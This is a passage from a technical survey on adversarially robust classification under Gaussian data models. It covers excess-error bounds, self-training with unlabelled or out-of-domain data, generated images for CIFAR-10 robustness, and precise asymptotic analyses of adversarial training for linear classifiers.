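‖ŵ‖₂δ = ½‖μ̂ − μ‖₂² − ½‖ẑ − z‖₂² − ½(‖w‖₂ − ‖ŵ‖₂)² + w·(ẑ − z).

The two subtracted squares can only reduce δ. The last term can't be positive either, because z lowers the score of the best classifier by as much as any allowed perturbation can. Errors in the estimated attack therefore never add to the bound, and what remains is

δ ≤ ‖μ̂ − μ‖₂² / (2‖ŵ‖₂).

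The average of n examples has a squared error of about d/n, and ‖ŵ‖₂ is close to r/2 when n is large. So δ is at most about d/(nr), and the excess robust error is at most about

e^(−r²/8)/√(2π) · d/(nr).

The excess error falls as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of many general learning bounds, because w minimises the robust error. Near a minimum, a small deviation in the weights raises the robust error only in proportion to the square of the deviation.

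If the learner must also estimate Σ, errors in the estimate Σ̂ change the factor 1/r in this bound to about 1/r + r/4. This doubles the bound at r = 2. For large r, the r/4 term is the source of the factor r in Dan and colleagues' general upper bound, e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n. Their lower bound has 1/r in place of r. When Σ is known, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant.

The exponential factor makes the excess error very small for large r, but the robust Bayes error shrinks at almost the same rate as r grows. With known covariance and ten examples per coordinate, the excess is at most about 0.13 percentage points for r = 4, where the optimum is 2.3%, and at most about 0.00017 points for r = 8, where the optimum is 0.0032%. In both cases the excess is at most about 5% or 6% of the optimum.

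### A lower bound from standard classification

Dan and colleagues prove the lower bound by showing that robust learning at ratio r is at least as hard in the worst case as standard learning at the same ratio. They take the mean μ′ of a standard problem and add the allowed perturbation that points most strongly in the direction of μ′, measured in noise units. This gives the mean μ of a robust problem in which the adversary's best shift moves μ exactly back to μ′. For example, with unit noise and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the standard mean (2, 1) becomes (2.5, 1.5).

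By the shift argument, any classifier's robust error on the new problem is at least its standard error on the old one, and the lowest possible errors in the two problems are equal. The classifier's excess robust error on the new problem is therefore at least its excess standard error on the old one. Li, Yi and colleagues (2017) had already proved a lower bound on that excess standard error in *Minimax Gaussian Classification & Clustering*.

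This argument compares the same classifier on two problems, but a learner would receive different training data in each and might therefore produce different classifiers. The published proof doesn't address this. The theorem still holds because it takes the worst case over all covariances, including those with noise so large compared with the attack budget that the attack has little effect. The robust problem is then almost identical to a standard one with ratio r.

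When the noise level is fixed, the robust problem can be easier than a standard problem with the same r. With isotropic noise and an ℓ2 budget, averaging gives an excess error of about e^(−r²/8)/√(2π) · d/(n(r + 2ε/σ)). For r = 2 and ε = σ, this is half the excess error in the standard problem. The class means in the robust problem are further apart before the attack, so the learner can estimate their direction more accurately.

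### Why averaging stops short of the optimum

The averaging classifier of Schmidt and colleagues has weights μ̂, which approach μ as n grows. Under an ℓ∞ attack, however, the best weights are the soft-thresholded mean. Unless this vector points in the same direction as μ, the averaging classifier's robust error stays above the optimum even as n goes to infinity.

Dan and colleagues show this in a simulation with 50 coordinates, unit noise and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. One coordinate of the mean is 0.6, 1.1 or 2.1, and the other 49 are 0.1, exactly the amount the adversary can erase. They trained both classifiers on up to 12,800 examples and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The excess error of the plug-in classifier kept falling towards zero, while that of the averaging classifier levelled off above zero.

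The formula for linear classifiers gives the levels at which averaging stops improving. (The paper labels the three cases 0.5, 1 and 2, which are half the values of r under its own definition.)

| r | Robust Bayes error | Averaging, unlimited data | Remaining excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 37.2% | 6.4 points |
| 2 | 15.9% | 19.9% | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.6 points |

For r = 2, averaging has a typical excess error of about 8.8 points with 100 examples, 4.5 with 800 and 4.1 with 12,800. If the learner knows the covariance, the plug-in rule's excess error at the same sample sizes is about 2.9, 0.4 and 0.02 points. The simulated plug-in rule also estimated the covariance, which adds error, especially at 100 examples.

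Averaging converges to the optimum when μ also gives the most robust weights, as it does for isotropic noise and an ℓ2 budget below ‖μ‖₂. In other cases, some excess error may remain even with unlimited data, but it may be too small to matter for a 1% target. For example, with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 5, ε = 0.5, and the coordinates of μ drawn from a standard normal, averaging has a robust error of about Φ(−12.0) in that limit, compared with an optimum of Φ(−12.9). The first error is many times larger than the second, but both are below 10⁻³⁰.

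### How an attack changes the rate

Standard and robust learning have nearly the same worst-case rate at equal r, but an attack lowers the ratio for a given data distribution. With unit isotropic noise and an ℓ2 budget below ‖μ‖₂, the exponential factor in the excess is larger under attack by

e^(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2).

(The paper's formula for the general case has the sign of the exponent reversed.) Dan and colleagues point out that this factor can vary widely. It is at most a constant if ε‖μ‖₂ is of order 1 or smaller, grows at least as a power of d if ε‖μ‖₂ is of order log d, and grows exponentially in d if ε‖μ‖₂ is of order d.

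For ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and ε = 1, the factor is about 12. With 50 coordinates, averaging needs about 370 examples to bring the excess standard error down to 0.01 percentage points, and about 4,500 to do the same for the excess robust error.

In the slides for their talk, *Optimal Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020), Dan and colleagues conclude that robust classification requires more data because the attack lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. This is true for a fixed absolute excess over the optimal error, but the attack also raises the optimum from 0.13% to 2.3%. To reduce the excess to a tenth of the optimum, the learner needs about 270 examples without an attack and about 200 with one.

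### How the d/n rate fits with the √d gap

The d/n rate for both kinds of learning is consistent with the √d gap between them because the two results apply to different numbers of examples. The d/n rate comes from approximating Φ by a straight line near −r/2. With known covariance, this approximation is accurate only if d/(2n) is small, which requires many more examples than coordinates. In the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning takes only about √d examples, so d/n is about √d and grows with the dimension.

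The approximation can fail badly, as in the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 5, ε = 0.5 and a mean of +1s and −1s. The attack halves the signal-to-noise ratio from 40 to r = 20, where the approximate formula gives an excess below 10⁻¹⁹ even with one training example. The table compares the plug-in rule's actual robust error, when the learner knows the noise, with the standard error of averaging in an unattacked problem with the same ratio.

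| Examples | Standard error at ratio 20 | Robust error at ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 2.5% | about 50% |
| 8 | 0.33% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The lower ratio explains part of the gap between standard and robust learning. With one training example, the standard error is 0.004% at a ratio of 40 and 16% at a ratio of 20. The robust error at a ratio of 20 is 99.99%, because the ℓ∞ adversary also exploits the noise in the learned weights. With sixteen examples, the robust error is lower than the standard error at a ratio of 20, because the robust problem's training data come from classes twice as far apart.

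The plug-in rule is also far from the best choice when examples are scarce. With four examples, it thresholds the average at 0.5 and has a robust error of about 50%, whereas thresholding at 3.6 gives about 8%. If the covariance is unknown, the learner can't use the rule until n exceeds d.

Standard learning also has an early stage in which the d/n rate does not apply. Li and colleagues show that with too few examples, even the best learned classifier is close to random guessing, and that the 1/n rate begins only once n is large enough. In the low-noise setting of Schmidt and colleagues, averaging needs only one example to get past this stage. When σ is of order √d, it needs on the order of d examples, which is why the √d gap disappears at that noise level.

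## Can unlabelled or generated data take the place of labelled examples?

In the Gaussian model, unlabelled examples can replace almost all of the labelled ones. A learner still needs on the order of √d inputs to become robust, but only a few need labels, because a classifier trained on those few is accurate enough on clean inputs to label the rest. Generated examples can't replace real ones this way in the Gaussian model, but they do make image classifiers more robust.

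### Self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, analyse a simple procedure called self-training.

1. Average the products yᵢxᵢ over the n labelled examples to get rough weights w₀.
2. Give each of u unlabelled inputs x a pseudo-label ŷ, the sign of w₀·x.
3. Average the products ŷx over the unlabelled inputs and use the result as the final weights.

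Some pseudo-labels are wrong. To see what they do to the average, write an unlabelled input as x = yμ + σg, where the learner doesn't know y. Then

ŷx = ŷyμ + σŷg,

and ŷy is +1 if the pseudo-label is right and −1 if it is wrong. If a share p of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the first terms average to (1 − 2p)μ. Wrong labels therefore shorten the signal without changing its direction.

The noise terms σŷg could still turn the weights, because the pseudo-label depends on the noise. An input whose noise points along w₀ is more likely to get the label +1. But only the component of g along w₀ affects the label. In every perpendicular direction, the noise averages out just as it does with true labels, with standard deviation σ/√u. As u grows, the final weights approach

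(1 − 2p)μ + 2σφ(μ·a/σ)a,

where a is the unit vector along w₀ and φ is the standard normal density. The second term has length at most 0.8σ. When σ is of order d^(1/4), this is tiny compared with the length of μ, which is √d.

For example, suppose d = 10,000, σ = 10, ε = 0.5, every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, and the learner has one labelled example. The rough weights w₀ are typically 84° from μ. They mislabel 16% of clean inputs, and their ℓ∞ robust error is 99.9%. With an unlimited unlabelled pool, the final weights are about 4° from μ, and their robust error is practically the lowest possible. The table compares typical robust errors for smaller pools with those from averaging the same number of inputs with their true labels.

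| Inputs in the pool | Robust error, true labels | Robust error, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32% | 77% |
| 50 | 4.1% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 5.4% |
| 200 | 0.005% | 0.23% |

If a fraction p of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p and the noise stays about the same, so u pseudo-labelled inputs help about as much as (1 − 2p)²u labelled ones. With 16% of the labels wrong, the learner needs about twice as many pseudo-labelled inputs as it would labelled ones.

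### How many unlabelled examples the theorems require

Carmon and colleagues set ‖μ‖₂ = √d and σ = (n₀d)^(1/4), where n₀ is a number of labelled examples that gives a useful but imperfect classifier. They prove that n₀ labelled examples and

u ≥ 288ε²√(n₀d)

unlabelled ones bring the expected robust error down to 0.1% or less, provided that ε is below 1/2 and ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds some constant. If every example has a true label, 4ε²√(n₀d) examples are enough.

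The factor of 72 between these two numbers comes mostly from conservative bounds in the proof. The proof assumes only that 1 − 2p is at least 1/6, which contributes a factor of 36, and a loose bound on the noise contributes another factor of 2. In the example above, the formula gives 7,200 unlabelled inputs, but about 240 are typically enough.

Self-training reduces the number of labels needed, but the lower bound for labelled data still applies to the total number of examples, labelled and unlabelled. A learner with true labels for the whole pool could ignore them, so having fewer labels can't make the task easier.

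Two other groups proved similar theorems at the same time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) also uses self-training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most.

| | Noise level σ | Labelled | Unlabelled | Robust error |
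|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | (n₀d)^(1/4) | n₀ | 288ε²√(n₀d) | at most 0.1% on average |
| Uesato and colleagues | at most d^(1/4)/32 | 1 | order ε²√d | at most 1%, with high probability |
| Zhai and colleagues | at most order d^(1/4) | 1 | order d | at most 1%, with high probability |

The theorem of Uesato and colleagues covers an easier case. At their noise level, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that makes practically no mistakes on clean inputs when the dimension d is large. Almost all the pseudo-labels are then correct, so self-training amounts to ordinary supervised averaging. Carmon and colleagues allow enough noise for a substantial share of the pseudo-labels to be wrong.

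The method of Zhai and colleagues uses no pseudo-labels. The two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin, so inputs have variance σ² + ‖μ‖₂² along μ and only σ² in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, therefore recovers the line through μ and −μ. It doesn't identify which end belongs to which class, so the method uses one labelled example to decide. In the example with σ = 10, this choice is wrong with probability Φ(−10), even though a classifier built from the same labelled example alone has a 16% error.

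Their requirement of order d unlabelled examples is probably higher than necessary. In their analysis, the error in the estimated direction is of order σ/√u, apart from a small constant, and this error would already be small for u somewhat above √d. The order-d requirement comes from a separate condition in the proof, u > d.

Zhai and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on Gaussian data. If a perturbed input gets the wrong label, then either the clean input already had the wrong label or the perturbation changed the classifier's output. Hence

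robust error ≤ standard error + instability,

where instability is the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the output. Measuring instability requires inputs but no labels. Their general theorem doesn't say how many unlabelled inputs a learner needs to make the instability small, which is why the Gaussian calculation is still useful.

### Unlabelled data from a different source

A large unlabelled pool usually contains inputs that belong to neither class. Carmon and colleagues model these as pure noise centred at the origin. If only a share α of the pool is relevant, the signal in the average is multiplied by a further factor of α, so the pool must be 1/α² times as large. For example, if half the inputs are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many in total, or twice as many if it removes the irrelevant ones first. Carmon and colleagues also prove that, when every coordinate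 of μ is 1, self-training can't improve on the 1/α² factor, up to constants.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, study unlabelled data whose class means differ from those of the task. They prove that a constant number of labelled examples and order ε²√d log d unlabelled ones still give a robust error of at most 1% for large d, if the difference in means is small enough.

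When the pool's classes have means ±μ̃, "small enough" means that the distance from μ̃ to μ is less than some fixed fraction (at most one half) of the length of μ̃, so the angle between the two vectors is less than 30°. Such an error in direction matters little when the signal is far stronger than the noise. For example, with d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, weights 30° away from μ have a robust error of at most 0.013%.

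Their theorem also allows non-Gaussian data passed through a nonlinear feature map, as long as the noise in every direction is at most of order d^(1/4). They suggest that images qualify because pixel values are bounded, but bounded pixels can vary together, which can make the noise in some directions of order √d.

For larger shifts, self-training can fail completely. If μ̃ is perpendicular to μ, for instance, the direction learned from the pool carries no information about the task. Deng and colleagues prove that the worst-case robust error is at least 49% once the distance from μ̃ to μ reaches the length of μ̃.

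The paper also claims that shifted data can be better than data from the task itself, and reports simulations where this happens. The example in its theorem doesn't establish this claim. Every coordinate of μ is 2ε and every coordinate of μ̃ is ε, so the two vectors point in the same direction. With enough data, both pools produce the same classifier, and with less data the shifted pool has a weaker signal.

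The claim is true for other means, however. In the earlier example with μ = (3, 1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, averaging data from the task itself gives a robust error of 2.9%. A pool with mean (2, 0) instead gives weights that almost ignore the second coordinate, which brings the error close to the optimum of 2.3%.

Unlabelled data with a very different mean can still help if the same coordinates separate the classes in both problems. Deng and colleagues use the unlabelled data to find these m coordinates, then train on the labelled data using only those. The number of labelled examples needed grows as √m instead of √d, apart from a factor of log d. With m = 100 and d = 10,000, √m is a tenth of √d. The method needs more labels than self-training, but it doesn't need μ̃ to be close to μ.

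### Replacing labels in image datasets

Nobody can calculate the robust error exactly on images, so researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A stronger attack can lower this number. The CIFAR-10 results below use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

The most direct test of the theory is to hide the labels of part of a training set and measure how much robustness is lost. All three groups did this. Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The last column shows what share of the improvement from extra labelled images remains when their labels are hidden.

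| Dataset and study | Labelled + unlabelled images | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With all labels | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues | 4,000 + 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues | 10,000 + 40,000 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues | 5,000 + 45,000 | 30.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% | 15% |
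| SVHN, Carmon and colleagues | 73,000 + 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |

In the first and last rows, the labels hardly matter. Zhai and colleagues report much smaller gains, which may be due to their training method. They take pseudo-labels from the network's current predictions during adversarial training, whereas Carmon and colleagues first train a separate, ordinary network and keep its labels fixed. When Carmon and colleagues tried a method that, like Zhai's, relied on current predictions, using 500,000 unlabelled images alongside CIFAR-10, it reached 56.5%, compared with 62.5% for fixed labels. They suggest that an adversarially trained network is never accurate enough on clean images to provide good labels.

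Uesato and colleagues also tested how much wrong labels matter. As they weakened the network that supplied the pseudo-labels, its error rose from 7% to 23%, but the final network's robust accuracy barely changed. When they randomly replaced half of the pseudo-labels with wrong ones, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. With ten classes, the right label is still the most common one even when half the labels are wrong, whereas in a two-class problem such labels would carry no information.

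Standard accuracy was much more sensitive to the labelling network's error rate, falling by about 0.78 points for each percentage point increase. This contrast agrees with the theory, in which a mediocre classifier can label the data for training a robust one.

### Adding 500,000 images to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but its creators chose them from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection gathered by web search. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues drew more images from this collection. They trained a network to separate CIFAR-10's ten classes from everything else, removed near-copies of the test images, and, for each class, kept the 50,000 images that the network assigned to it most confidently. A second network, with 96.0% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, supplied the pseudo-labels.

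Adversarial training on the combined data reached a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, then a leading adversarial training method, on CIFAR-10 alone. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The extra images also raised the robust accuracy that Carmon and colleagues could prove, rather than test with attacks, from 58.6% to 63.8% for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

About 100,000 extra images gave half the robustness gain of 500,000. Robustness still improved noticeably when Carmon and colleagues replaced half of the extra images with random ones from the larger collection. A network trained with the 500,000 extra images and only 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images beat one trained on all 50,000 labelled images without extra data.

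Uesato and colleagues took images from the same collection, but chose them differently and used a stronger attack. With the same network size, TRADES reached 52.6% robust accuracy without extra images, and their method reached 53.4% with 200,000. With 500,000, robust accuracy fell to 49.0%, which they attribute to a larger share of images from outside the ten classes. Making the network about three times deeper raised robust accuracy with 200,000 images to 56.3%.

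Deng and colleagues tested how carefully one has to choose the extra images. They collected 500,000 from an image search engine within hours, using keywords related to the CIFAR-10 classes. The predictions of a network trained on CIFAR-10 matched the search categories for only 68% of them. Adding these images still gave a robust accuracy of 58.8%. In a separate test on SVHN, the benefit of extra images shrank as they added more random noise to them.

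### Images from generative models

A generative model learns from a set of images and then produces new ones. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained such models only on CIFAR-10's own training images. Adding the generated images to the training data raised robust accuracy to 66.10%, about 9 points above the best earlier result without external data. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached 70.69% with a newer diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. They also used no external datasets, and they beat earlier results that had used them.

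The Gaussian model does not predict these gains. Suppose a learner estimates the mean as μ̂ from n labelled examples and then generates new examples from N(yμ̂, σ²I). As their number grows, the average of yx over the generated examples approaches μ̂, which the learner already had. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, averaging four labelled examples gave a robust error of 71%, and adding a million generated examples would leave the error at 71%.

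The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies however good the generator is, because it covers every learning algorithm whose only input is the n original examples. Fitting a generator to those examples, sampling from it and training on the samples is one such algorithm. Generated data can overcome the bound only if the generator has learned from other examples, which should then count towards n.

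Generated data can still help a learner that uses its examples inefficiently. In the same problem, if a generator used the soft-thresholded mean, plain averaging of its output would lower the robust error to about 8%. The generated examples would pass on the generator's better estimate of μ without adding information about μ. A diffusion model may do something similar for a network, if its design suits images better than the network's usual training does.

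### Do the gains confirm the Gaussian explanation?

The experiments support the prediction that robust training benefits from more inputs and needs few extra labels. But the general inequality of Zhai and colleagues gives the same prediction without assuming anything about the shape of the data distribution. Uesato and colleagues explain their own results this way, arguing that networks already have a low standard error and that unlabelled images mainly reduce instability. The success of pseudo-labels is therefore weak evidence for the Gaussian account in particular.

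In the Gaussian model, plain averaging becomes robust once it has enough data, with no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, however, when Carmon and colleagues also ran self-training without adversarial training, using the same 500,000 extra images, clean accuracy rose to 96.4% but robust accuracy was 0%. The extra data improved robustness only when the training method was already designed for it.

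Extra images also reduce overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. In one run by Zhai and colleagues on all 50,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 97% on the training images and 50% on the test images. Carmon and colleagues found that robust accuracy began to fall towards the end of training without the extra images, but not with them. Without the extra images, their usual settings gave 50.8%. Using the settings published with TRADES and choosing the best network from an earlier stage of training raised this to 54.1%. Comparing against the 50.8% baseline would have overstated the benefit of the extra images by about 3 points.

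Overfitting is compatible with the Gaussian account, because estimation noise also keeps the averaging classifier from generalising well when it has too few examples. But new realistic images are not the only remedy for overfitting. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images, made by random Gaussian sampling, can improve robustness, although they add no new information about what cats or ships look like.

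Model size also complicates the comparison. Uesato and colleagues found that, under the stronger attack, 200,000 extra images added 0.8 points when the network stayed the same size, and a deeper network added another 2.9. They had noticed that with so many images the original network fitted even its training data poorly. A larger dataset may therefore help only with a larger network, but their comparison doesn't show how well the deeper network would have done without the extra images. Separating such effects is one purpose of scaling-law studies such as *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

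Generative models can help without supplying more examples. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the internal representations of diffusion models are partly robust, and that aligning a classifier's representations with them consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets. The number of training examples alone can't explain that improvement.

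## What do adversarial training and neural networks find on Gaussian data?

The bounds so far describe the best a learner could do with its data. In practice, people minimise a loss by gradient descent, which can produce a worse classifier than the data allow. Theorists can predict the result of adversarial training almost exactly for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. Their results for neural networks cover fewer settings, but they include cases where training misses a robust solution and one where it finds the best possible solution.

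Adversarial training of a linear classifier chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖\* ),

where ℓ is a decreasing convex loss, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−t)) or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t). The worst perturbation lowers every score by the same amount, ε‖w‖\*, so the learner doesn't need to search for adversarial examples. The budget used in training need not equal the one the classifier faces later.

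### When n and d grow in proportion

When n grows with d fixed, estimation errors vanish. When both grow with n/d constant, the errors persist, but the random fluctuations in their size disappear. Two groups worked out in 2020 how adversarial training behaves in this second limit: Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, and Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*.

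With isotropic noise, the robust error of a linear classifier depends on w only through its length along μ, its length perpendicular to μ, and its dual norm, so a theory of training only has to predict these three numbers.

Both groups use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. They rewrite training as a game in which one player chooses the d weights w and the other chooses n numbers v, one per training example. The noise enters through the product vᵀGw, where G is an n × d matrix of independent normal draws. The theorem lets them replace this product with ‖w‖₂(g·v) + ‖v‖₂(h·w), where g and h are random vectors. The new game has the same value in the limit, and its solution has the same three lengths. Each coordinate now contributes separately, so sums over coordinates turn into averages and only a few unknown numbers remain. For ℓ∞ attacks, Taheri and colleagues get a min-max problem in eight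 scalars.

The simplest case is ℓ2 perturbations of size at most ε with noise N(0, I). Let u be the cosine of the angle between w and μ. The standard error is Φ(−u‖μ‖₂) and the robust error is Φ(−(u‖μ‖₂ − ε)), so both fall as u rises.

What training does depends on whether the data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under attack. If they are, the loss can be pushed as close to zero as one likes, and gradient descent converges in direction to a maximum-margin classifier. For ℓ2 budgets, its margin is the largest κ for which some u satisfies

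u² + (n/d) · E[ max(κ − u‖μ‖₂ + g, 0)² ] ≤ 1,

where g is a standard normal variable.

Suppose the weights have length 1. Their component along μ has squared length u² and gives each training example a score of u‖μ‖₂ plus noise. The maximum in the condition is the amount by which this score falls short of κ. The other components, with total squared length 1 − u², must make up the shortfalls of all n examples by fitting their noise in those directions. This gets harder as the number of examples per dimension grows, so κ falls.

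The data are robustly separable when κ exceeds ε. For a mean of length 1, the equation gives a limit of about 3.7 examples per dimension without an attack, 2.3 for ε = 0.25 and 1.5 for ε = 0.5. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that the transition is sharp, with the probability that the data are separable approaching 1 below the limit and 0 above it.

### A predicted curve

Suppose there are two examples per dimension, the mean has length 1, and the learner uses the hinge loss. Solving the scalar equations for different training budgets gives the following errors, with robust error measured at a test budget of 0.5.

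| Training budget | Standard error | Robust error | Equivalent share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 28.2% | 46.9% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 24.5% | 42.4% | 46% |
| 0.75 | 22.3% | 39.7% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 21.2% | 38.3% | 88% |
| just below 1.22 | 20.7% | 37.6% | 100% |
| (μ known) | 15.9% | 30.9% | |

The curve starts flat because, while the data are robustly separable, an ℓ2 attack lowers every training margin by the same amount for all weights of a given length, so the direction with the largest margin doesn't depend on the budget. Beyond a budget of 0.33, the data are no longer separable, and adversarial training reduces both errors. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi report the same pattern for every n/d they tried. In their experiments with 400 coordinates, averages over 100 runs lay almost exactly on the predicted curves.

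The last column explains the improvement. At the minimum of the loss, w points in the same direction as the weighted sum of the products yᵢxᵢ, with weights sᵢ = −ℓ′(tᵢ), where tᵢ is the example's score after the attack. Examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin have little or no influence. The scalar equations imply that

u/√(1 − u²) = ‖μ‖₂ · √(n/d) · E[s]/√(E[s²]).

If all examples have equal weight, the last factor is 1 and the formula describes plain averaging. Unequal weights have the same effect as averaging only a share E[s]²/E[s²] of the examples. Ordinary training gives the difficult examples so much weight that it does no better here than averaging a quarter of the data. A larger training budget lowers every score, so more examples influence the classifier. The weights are nearly equal just below a budget of 1.22, which is the length of the average of the yᵢxᵢ. At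 larger budgets the best choice is w = 0, which does not define a classifier.

Averaging is the best possible rule for isotropic noise and ℓ2 attacks when the learner has no prior knowledge of the mean's direction. Ordinary training has a standard error of 28.2%, compared with the 20.7% achievable from the same data. The best training budget here is far above the test budget, because a larger budget helps by making training use the examples more evenly rather than by matching the attack.

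Under the formula, u approaches 1 as n/d grows, for any fixed training budget below ‖μ‖₂. Taheri and colleagues prove for ℓ2 attacks that when the mean has length 1, the robust error approaches the robust Bayes error in this limit for every training budget from 0 to 1.

### ℓ∞ attacks and other data models

Under an ℓ∞ budget the penalty is ε‖w‖₁, which differs between weight vectors of the same Euclidean length, so the budget affects the direction of w even when the data are separable. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that adversarial training raises the standard error in this separable case. When the data are not separable, increasing the training budget first lowers the standard error and then raises it, and the turning point depends on n/d. The eventual rise makes sense because with a very large budget only the few coordinates with the largest averages keep any weight.

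Taheri and colleagues plot errors against n/d for the hinge loss. When examples are very scarce, the standard error hardly depends on the training budget. With somewhat more data, a small budget reduces it, and with plenty of data adversarial training increases it. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar reversal in neural networks trained on digits. In the hinge-loss plots, the best training budget for robustness is usually larger than the test budget and shrinks as the amount of data grows. The standard and robust errors both keep falling as n/d grows, with a sharp drop just after the separability limit. In linear regression, however, the error can rise near the point where the model just fits its training data, which is called double descent.

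*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of analysis to data that are not class-conditional. All inputs come from one Gaussian centred at the origin, and a noisy linear rule with weights θ₀ assigns the labels. Without label noise, the standard error is the angle between the learned and true weights, measured under the inputs' covariance, divided by 180°. The robust error adds the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies close enough to the boundary for an attack to push it across. Because the boundary passes through the densest part of the data, even a classifier with the true weights θ₀ has a positive robust error.

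In this model the coordinates come in blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the label, exposure to attack and level of protection during training. Eight coupled equations determine the outcome. All forms of adversarial training perform equally well with a single block once data are abundant, but they differ when there are several blocks. Tanner and colleagues identify some directions that training can protect without losing accuracy and others where protection reduces accuracy. Protecting all directions equally is an effective defence. These differences can't appear in a model with isotropic noise and an ℓ2 budget, like the one behind the table above.

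### When a surrogate loss leads to the right classifier

Training minimises a surrogate, such as the logistic loss, because the robust error is hard to minimise. A surrogate is calibrated if minimising it also minimises the robust error. Convex surrogates are not calibrated in general, but Dobriban and colleagues show that they can be calibrated under stronger conditions.

For linear classifiers on two-class Gaussian data with a known distribution, minimising the expected adversarial loss gives the most robust classifier for almost any decreasing loss. The score after the attack is normal with mean w·μ − ε‖w‖\* and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), and the robust error depends only on their ratio. For any weights w, the most robust weights can be rescaled so that their scores have the same standard deviation. The rescaled weights then have at least as high a mean score, so their expected loss is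 no higher. The minimiser of the expected loss therefore points in the most robust direction, provided that a minimiser exists and some weights have a positive mean score after the attack. This holds for any norm and any covariance. The loss need not be convex, though convexity makes the minimum easier to find.

When the classes have unequal frequencies, the classifier also needs an offset, and the choice of loss matters more. Adversarial training with the logistic loss still finds the optimal robust classifier. On data that the adversary has shifted by its best vector z, the true log-odds of the classes are a linear function of x, and this function minimises the logistic loss. No allowed perturbation raises the function's loss more than this shift does, so the function also minimises the adversarial loss.

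Calibration describes a loss's behavior with unlimited data, so the training budget can still affect the error when data is limited. For a mean of length 1, as in the table above, the hinge loss is calibrated for every training budget below 1. But with two examples per dimension, the classifier trained with it has a standard error of 28.2% for a budget of 0 and 22.3% for a budget of 0.75.

### When more data make a classifier worse

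Two 2020 papers, one by Chen, Min, Zhang and Karbasi and the other by Min, Chen and Karbasi, examine whether more data always help adversarially trained linear models. Dobriban and colleagues summarise the two papers as concluding that more data may widen the generalisation gap. According to Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, the second paper uses a linear loss, ℓ(t) = −t, and the effect of more data depends on the adversary's strength.

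A linear loss has no minimum unless something limits the weights. Suppose each weight must lie between −1 and 1 and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. If a coordinate's average exceeds ε in absolute value, its trained weight is +1 or −1, matching the sign of the average. Otherwise the weight is 0. Unlike soft-thresholding, this rule gives a coordinate that barely passes the threshold as much weight as the strongest one.

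For example, suppose one coordinate has mean 2, 100 others have mean 0.3, and the noise has unit variance. An adversary with a budget of 0.4 can cancel the signal in the weak coordinates. The table gives approximate average errors.

| Examples | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 83% |
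| 20 | 0.45% | 2.2% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 5.0% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 6.2% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| unlimited | 0.07% | 2.3% | 5.5% |

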